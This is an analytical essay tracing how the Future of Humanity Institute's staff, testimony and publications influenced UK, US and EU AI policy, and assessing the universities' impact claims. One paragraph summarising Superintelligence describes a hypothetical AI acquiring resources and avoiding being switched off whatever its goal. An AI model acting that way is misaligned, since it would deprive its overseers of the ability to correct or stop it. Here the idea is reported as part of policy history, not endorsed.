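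These careers suggest that FHI was good at finding and training people whom governments would later need. AI governance was a small field in 2017, so this may have been one of the most useful things FHI did. But governments hired or appointed them after AI had become a political priority, and both had done other work in the meantime, so FHI can't take credit for their decisions in government. Any influence Leung has on ministers today also isn't evidence that Cotton-Barratt persuaded one in 2016.

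### Did the network have too much influence?

Critics see the same careers as part of a problem. In September 2023, *Politico* published an article by Laurie Clarke arguing that people connected with effective altruism were shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. The movement, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good, had close ties to FHI. Critics worry that a few wealthy donors pay for the research institutes, the think tanks that turn research into proposals, and the training of people who then work in government. Officials may therefore mistake one opinion for several independent ones, and people who care more about discrimination or surveillance may lack comparable funding.

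Some evidence supports this picture. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of FHI's expansion, also funded GovAI after it left Oxford. Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million during the move, and the funders he thanked also included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and CSER. Ord sat on GovAI's new advisory board, and the Centre for Effective Altruism provided GovAI's legal and financial home. GovAI removed one donor's name from the report because the donor wanted to stay anonymous, and described the donor only as a non-profit with money from outside the AI industry.

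Ord's proposal to the Lords gives the critics an even better example. He told them that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. If the government had accepted the whole proposal, people from one small community could have designed a national system for managing risk, helped to pay for it, filled some of its senior jobs and run the institute that audited it. They might have done all this well, but an auditor from that community would still have found it hard to report that the money should go to something else.

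In Ord's defence, he made the offer in evidence that Parliament published, so anyone could object to it. He also left the main decisions with the government, which would appoint the Deputy National Security Adviser, and the adviser could reject the institute's advice. Few people outside this community had costed plans for preventing human extinction, so a government that wanted such plans didn't have many other sources.

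Organisations with quite different aims also place people in government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that Blair's institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to the department responsible for AI policy. The technology company Faculty also placed an employee there. In one case, Blair's institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then immediately seconded that person back to the same job. GovAI's few known secondments are not unusual by comparison, but that doesn't make them harmless. These cases suggest that the problem is how the department uses outside staff, whatever those staff believe about AI.

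The UK's policies are perhaps the best argument against the critics. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the UK relied on existing regulators until 2022 and paid most attention to present-day harms. It then set up a safety institute and hosted an international summit, but did not regulate development of the most advanced AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not by July 2025. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still lists no bill on frontier AI. Ritchie and his co-authors all wrote as part of GovAI, so they aren't neutral, but their account of whether the UK has passed such a law is easy to check.

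Before 2021, FHI and its allies had good access to committees and officials, but ministers mostly did something other than what they advised. A critic could object that laws are the wrong test of influence, because the network got summits and a new institute, which take up ministers' attention and public money. That objection is reasonable for 2023 but fits the earlier years much less well.

The public learned about one GovAI scholar's time in government only because a relative had to fill in a form. The government could settle part of the argument by routinely publishing which outside organisations have staff on secondment in each department, who pays those staff and what they work on. It could do this without revealing any confidential advice.

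## How the institute's publications reached governments

FHI's publications could reach officials who had never met anyone from the institute. The most likely to have done so were Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the surveys of AI researchers on when machines would match people, the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study of China's AI strategy. Anyone can check whether an official document cites a publication, whereas a secondee's advice usually stays in a department's files. But a citation shows only that someone who worked on the document had come across the publication, so it matters whether it was cited to support a decision or just as background.

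### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals are independent, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A machine far cleverer than people could therefore have almost any goal, and it would probably have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off whatever that goal was. He called the difficulty of making such a machine safe the control problem. He also compared kinds of superintelligent system, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and discussed what might happen if countries raced to build one.

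Oxford described the book's effects in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, an impact case study it submitted to the 2021 research audit. It reported 250,000 copies sold, translations into 31 languages and an audience of over 7 million people. Oxford probably got the audience figure by counting views of Bostrom's TED talk, which had 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, exactly 7 million in total.

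Oxford named no government document that relied on the book, though it had good reason to. Its evidence consists of press coverage, endorsements by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and comments from readers, one of whom wanted to change careers to work on the control problem. This evidence shows that the book was famous, and fame can affect policy indirectly. The MPs who questioned Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2016 began the session with a remark by Musk about demons, but they could have heard Musk's worries without knowing where he got them.

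The US government discussed the book's subject in its October 2016 report on AI, after public workshops that included one on safety and control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the control problem, had sent comments. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called the result very promising because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. That reading is generous, since the report also concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Even if *Superintelligence* helped to get the subject discussed, the government didn't accept the book's main message.

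The best evidence that *Superintelligence* changed anyone's decisions comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive wrote in 2016 that the book was one of the reasons he had become convinced that AI risk was important. One of its programme officers also told Oxford by email that Bostrom's work had directly influenced its decisions. By Oxford's count, Open Philanthropy had committed almost $115 million to reducing AI risk since 2015. It was FHI's largest donor and so not neutral, but the chief executive published his account long before Oxford needed a testimonial, and it describes a change from an earlier view. No government official has said anything comparable about the book.

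### Dates from the surveys

FHI also helped to supply estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, which is what officials most often want to know about it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of 170 people, most of whom answered in 2012 or 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Beckstead and Ord had used only the 29 answers from highly cited researchers. Most of the other answers came from people who had attended specialist conferences, including one that Sandberg says FHI hosted in Oxford. These attendees had probably thought about the question more than most computer scientists had, but they were also more likely to have entered the field because they expected such machines.

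Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, began a larger series of surveys in 2016. Her co-authors on the first included Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans of FHI. They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only that machines do most jobs as well as a typical person.

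The survey results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) partly supported both sides of the debate about Bostrom's book. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. But only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct, and half put its chance at 40% or less.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The latest round dates from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round.

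| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, mostly 2012 to 2013 | 170 | 2040 to 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the median expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of an equally severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

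These are still opinions, and they depend a great deal on the question. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every *task*. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is made of tasks, and Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. A more basic problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how much to trust anyone's probabilities.

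FHI's own researchers brought the first survey into official documents. Beckstead and Ord used it in their chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors used it in their report for Finland's foreign ministry. Cotton-Barratt also gave MPs a date between 2040 and 2050, which matches the survey, though he referred to several surveys without naming them. In all three cases, the researchers used the numbers to support a request for more attention or research, and none of these requests led to a decision that depended on the date.

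The later rounds of the survey have reached official readers without FHI's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments, includes *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, in its very long reference list. The assessment summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so the paper is almost by definition background. AI Impacts did most of the work on that round, and FHI can take credit only for helping to start the series.

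Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey round was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. Many people had heard of it, but the ranking is weak evidence of whether officials used it.

### The 47% that had nothing to do with extinction

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate of how many jobs machines could take over was easier for governments to take up. They worked on it at the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed alongside FHI, and published it as a working paper in 2013. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to identify the features that the automatable ones shared, such as needing little creativity or social skill, and used it to score all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations that accounted for 47% of American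 jobs were rated at high risk of automation.

The number describes what machines might technically be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. It is not a forecast of unemployment, because people may be cheaper to employ than machines and new jobs may appear. Sandberg calls the claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

In its October 2016 report, the White House's National Science and Technology Council promised a second report on automation and the economy. The second report, published that December, cited estimates of the share of jobs under threat that ranged from 9% to 47%. The 47% estimate was Frey and Osborne's. The 9% estimate came from economists writing for the OECD, who examined the tasks within each job and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate.

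This was a prominent place for a working paper from Oxford. But a range from 9% to 47% could justify almost any policy on jobs, and the White House would have had to consider retraining workers at either end of it. The paper's estimate probably spread easily because governments already had labour departments, unemployment statistics and voters who worried about their jobs, so nobody had to accept a new theory first. By contrast, no minister was responsible for superintelligence, and there was no agreed figure on it to quote in a speech.

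### A report with two owners

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was easier for officials to use than Bostrom's book, because security agencies already dealt with people who misuse technology. It had 26 authors from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere, and grew out of a 2017 workshop that FHI and CSER organised. It argued that AI would make some existing attacks much cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. A criminal who would otherwise write a few convincing fraudulent emails by hand might send thousands, each adapted to its victim. A terrorist might use a swarm of drones without needing a pilot for each one.

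*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider how others might misuse their results. It also suggested that it might sometimes be wise to assess a paper's risks before publishing it. Computer security already had similar customs, such as privately telling a browser's developer about a flaw and often waiting for a fix before making it public.

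In its case study on CSER for the same audit, *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, Cambridge names two official documents that cite the report. One is the Lords committee's 2018 report, which cites it as the source for an invented email. The other is *AI: Using Standards to Mitigate Risks*, by a programme in which American officials and company staff work together under the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It cites the report in its third footnote, which suggests that the citation supports introductory material more than a conclusion. The programme's reports don't commit either agency to anything.

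Oxford credits the Lords' recommendation about awareness of misuse to Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence. It doesn't mention the report as an influence on this recommendation, although the report's 26 authors had asked for much the same thing and Oxford lists the report among the research behind its case study.

Cambridge says the report prompted workshops that CSER organised with the Alan Turing Institute and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on how societies can keep reliable information as AI makes propaganda easier. If so, a government body spent staff time on the subject because of the report. It isn't clear what the laboratory did afterwards.

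Cambridge also says that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The results concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in a smaller version because it feared misuse. The delay followed the report's advice, but Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were both at OpenAI, had helped write the report, so it is hard to say that outside researchers persuaded the company to adopt the policy.

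### Deciphering China's AI dream

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which FHI published in March 2018, Ding studied China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He compared it with earlier Chinese technology plans and questioned the common idea that the central government directed all of the country's AI development, since companies and local governments had started much of it before the plan existed.

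He also tried to measure how far China had got in AI. He chose four things that a country needs for AI (computer chips, data, research talent and companies), estimated each country's share of the world total for each, and averaged the results. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, which he measured by the number of people with mobile phones. This is a crude measure, because having many phone users doesn't supply other kinds of data, such as the X-rays needed to train a medical system. The average also treats all four as equally important, so a reader who thought data mattered most would have judged China much closer to the United States.

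Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" gave policymakers a reason to doubt the strongest claims about Chinese supremacy. The best-documented way it reached a government was Ding's 2019 testimony to a congressional commission, which used some of the same comparisons as background. Oxford's case study mentions neither the paper nor the testimony, perhaps because Ding was a doctoral student, but they are a better example of specialised research reaching legislators than some that it includes.

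### What a citation database counts

Overton, a commercial database of policy documents, is a less selective source of citations than a university's own list. According to Szomszor and Adie (2022) in *Overton*, it collects documents from official and other websites and uses software to search the text for references (Adie works for the company). According to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), Overton counts a reference as scholarly only if the work has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to most journal articles.

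In December 2020 the database had about 8.5 million links from policy documents to 3.2 million scholarly works, an average of 2.6 per cited work. Policy documents had cited only about 5% of the publications with a DOI in Scopus, a large index of academic literature, so even one policy citation is unusual for an academic paper. The database has since grown, and *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports 17.5 million policy documents and 6.9 million works that they cite.

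*Science cited in policy documents* (2024) explains that the "policy documents" in Overton come from think tanks and charities as well as governments. FHI researchers helped to write *Future Proof* with a think tank in 2021. If Overton covers that think tank, any FHI paper they cited in it would gain a policy citation, even if no official had read the paper.

The database also misses a good deal. Officials often don't write like academics, and *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (2024) notes that they may cite studies only occasionally and without a scientific format. For FHI there are more particular problems:

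- Oxford identifies *Superintelligence* by its ISBN, as one would expect for a book, and gives no DOI.
- The malicious-use report has a DOI from Cambridge's repository, but readers can also get it elsewhere, and a footnote to another copy might not match.
- Institute reports such as Ding's often have no DOI at all.
- The Commons committee learned of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the paper on AI "kill switches", from BBC News and cited the BBC. Overton would have no reason to connect that footnote with FHI.

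A DOI helps readers find an article only if people copy it correctly. In its case study, Oxford left off the first two digits of the DOI for a journal article by Bostrom.

Published Overton counts for FHI's works are hard to find, and neither university included one. Their absence may not matter much. Szomszor and Adie thought the data good enough to help evaluate research on some subjects, such as health, economics, social care and the environment, but it is harder to use for AI governance, where much of the work comes out as reports. The table shows the uses of each publication that can be traced without Overton.

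| Publication | Type | Official use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Book | None in Oxford's case study | None shown |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Chapter in a book that Müller edited | UK Chief Scientific Adviser's evidence volume; report for Finland | Supported requests for attention and research |
| AI Impacts surveys | Preprints, then peer-reviewed articles | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for the 2023 round | Background |
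| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Institute report | Lords committee; US public-private programme | Background in the Lords, probably also in the US |
| *Deciphering China's AI Dream* | Institute report | Author's testimony to a US commission | Background |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Peer-reviewed conference paper | Commons committee, through the BBC | Background |
| Frey and Osborne's estimate | Working paper, then peer-reviewed article | White House report on automation | Top of a range of estimates |

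Peer review doesn't seem to have made much difference to whether officials used a publication. They apparently cared more about whether it was timely and easy to understand. The White House used Frey and Osborne's figure before a journal published it, and the Lords cited the malicious-use report within weeks of its release. Cambridge told the auditors that everything on its list, including this report, had been peer reviewed, while Oxford called it a "research report", separate from its journal article and conference papers.

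### Oxford's claims and Cambridge's

The audit gave each university about 750 words to describe the impact of a piece of research, and allowed up to ten supporting sources. In the previous audit, the University of Oxford had relied heavily on invitations Bostrom had received to speak and advise. Its evidence included a meeting in which a US presidential commission mentioned him several times. By 2021, Oxford was pointing to specific recommendations.

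| Claim | Proof offered | What the proof can show |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford: Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed the Commons committee's proposal for an AI commission | Paragraph numbers in the report | Access and citation |
| Oxford: the Lords recommended more PhD places and awareness of misuse after hearing from FHI | Paragraph numbers in the report | Access, perhaps citation |
| Oxford: the all-party group on AI asked for more attention to other countries after quoting Dafoe | Page numbers and a quotation | Citation, and perhaps adoption by a group without powers |
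| Oxford: *Superintelligence* helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety | The chief executive's essay and an email | Probable influence on a funder's decision |
| Cambridge: CSER created the all-party group for future generations | Statement by the group's coordinator | Probable counterfactual influence |
| Cambridge: CSER's work led to Lord Bird's draft Future Generations Bill | Statement attributed to Bird | Influence on a proposed law |
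| Cambridge: CSER had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's AI White Paper | A copy of its own advice | Access |
| Cambridge: CSER inspired Finland to commission a report on existential risk | Statement by a professor at Tampere | An outsider's opinion |

Oxford describes FHI's influence in vague terms. It says FHI's testimony "informed" one recommendation and that two others came "following" its evidence. Both can be true even if the committee ignored the evidence. The Lords asked for PhD places to be "further expanded", which suggests the expansion had already begun, and Michael Wooldridge had also asked for more PhDs. Oxford also dates Cotton-Barratt's testimony to 24 March 2016, two months too early.

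The paragraph numbers still show where to look. The numbers for the Lords report all come well after its first 99 paragraphs, which never cite FHI's evidence. Oxford gives two paragraph numbers for each recommendation, and one of the two paragraphs may refer to Bostrom or FHI.

The quotation from Dafoe is the closest match. He told the all-party group on AI in October 2017 that AI was both a national and an international issue, and the group advised policymakers to apply "both a national and international lens". The group clearly listened to him, but few people would disagree with his point, and the government did not have to follow the group's advice.

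Oxford has weaker grounds for claiming influence on AI companies. It says that FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" contributed to OpenAI's 2020 report on trustworthy AI, which OpenAI then promised to follow in part. But Brundage had left in August 2018, according to Oxford's own staff list, and OpenAI had led the report itself.

Cambridge has better testimony, since two of its statements address what would have happened without CSER. According to its case study, the coordinator of the group for future generations said that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research, and Bird confirmed that neither his campaign nor the draft bill would. The coordinator's statement is easy to believe, because CSER's researchers set up the group and CSER hosted its secretariat for a year. But setting up such a group doesn't require persuading Parliament, since any interested MPs and peers can form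 one. Bird's statement is stronger evidence because he is a legislator, though he also co-chaired the group.

Cambridge's claims also conflict with the dates. It credits a 2018 paper with the idea for the group, but the group was already co-hosting Bostrom's talk in July 2017. Presumably the paper's authors had an early draft by then. Cambridge also claims to have influenced the White Paper through two written submissions. One was probably CSER's response to the Commission's consultation, which CSER sent after the White Paper had come out, too late to influence it. The other could have had an effect, but a copy of it would not prove that the Commission used its advice.

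Oxford and Cambridge both claim credit for some of the same events. Each lists the malicious-use report as its own research. Cambridge's short public account, *Existential risk: building a field and influencing policy*, presents the report as a result of CSER's methods and does not mention FHI. Cambridge also takes credit for inspiring a Finnish report that people connected to FHI wrote. Oxford had claimed in the previous audit that Bostrom's work inspired the founding of CSER, which might allow it to count all of CSER's achievements as well. The audit did not require the universities to divide the credit, and neither had a reason to do so voluntarily.

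### How publications and advice fed each other

Oxford's case study lists six publications as the research behind its claims, but its three examples of changed government or parliamentary policy all depend on people speaking or submitting evidence. It doesn't show that any committee or group used one of the six. Perhaps nobody checked, but advice also normally works this way. A witness reads or writes the research, then explains it in plain language, and listeners who are convinced cite the witness rather than the research.

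Cotton-Barratt took the dates he gave in his testimony, "2040 to 2050", from a survey of 170 people. An MP who repeated them in a report would probably have cited the transcript of the hearing. Anyone counting citations would then have attributed the influence to direct engagement, although Cotton-Barratt would have had no dates to give without the survey.

The institute's publications probably also led to invitations. Bostrom's talk at the United Nations, his appearance before the Lords and the meeting of the all-party groups all came after *Superintelligence*, and Ding's testimony came a year after his study. The people who invited them have not explained why, and both men had other qualifications. But the Lords probably knew of Bostrom's book when they chose him, a philosopher, for the opening session of an inquiry into AI.

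Bostrom's book also contributed indirectly, by helping to convince Open Philanthropy that AI risk deserved money. Open Philanthropy then paid for much of the expansion of FHI's AI governance team, and members of that team sent advice to the European Commission in 2020.

The malicious-use report seems to be the clearest example of a publication reaching a committee without a witness, because it came out after the Lords had finished taking evidence. But the committee already knew FHI and CSER, and Beard, Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on both CSER's submission and the report, so whoever added the footnote may have noticed the report because the names were familiar. *The Precipice* may be a better example, since a speechwriter for Boris Johnson could simply have bought a copy.

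The influence of consultation responses is the hardest to trace. GovAI's response to the European Commission cited several papers by its own researchers and friends. If an official followed one of those references and used the paper, the Commission's memorandum, which doesn't name GovAI, would show neither step. The response might only have pointed an official to the right paper, or the paper might have mattered only because the response made it relevant to a law.

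The usual records also favour either papers or evidence given to committees. Overton's scholarly counts include journal articles but leave out written evidence, which has no DOI. A committee's footnotes favour people who sent evidence or appeared before it, because the clerk already has those documents. A comparison based only on Overton's counts would make FHI's papers look more influential than its witnesses, and one based only on footnotes would do the opposite.
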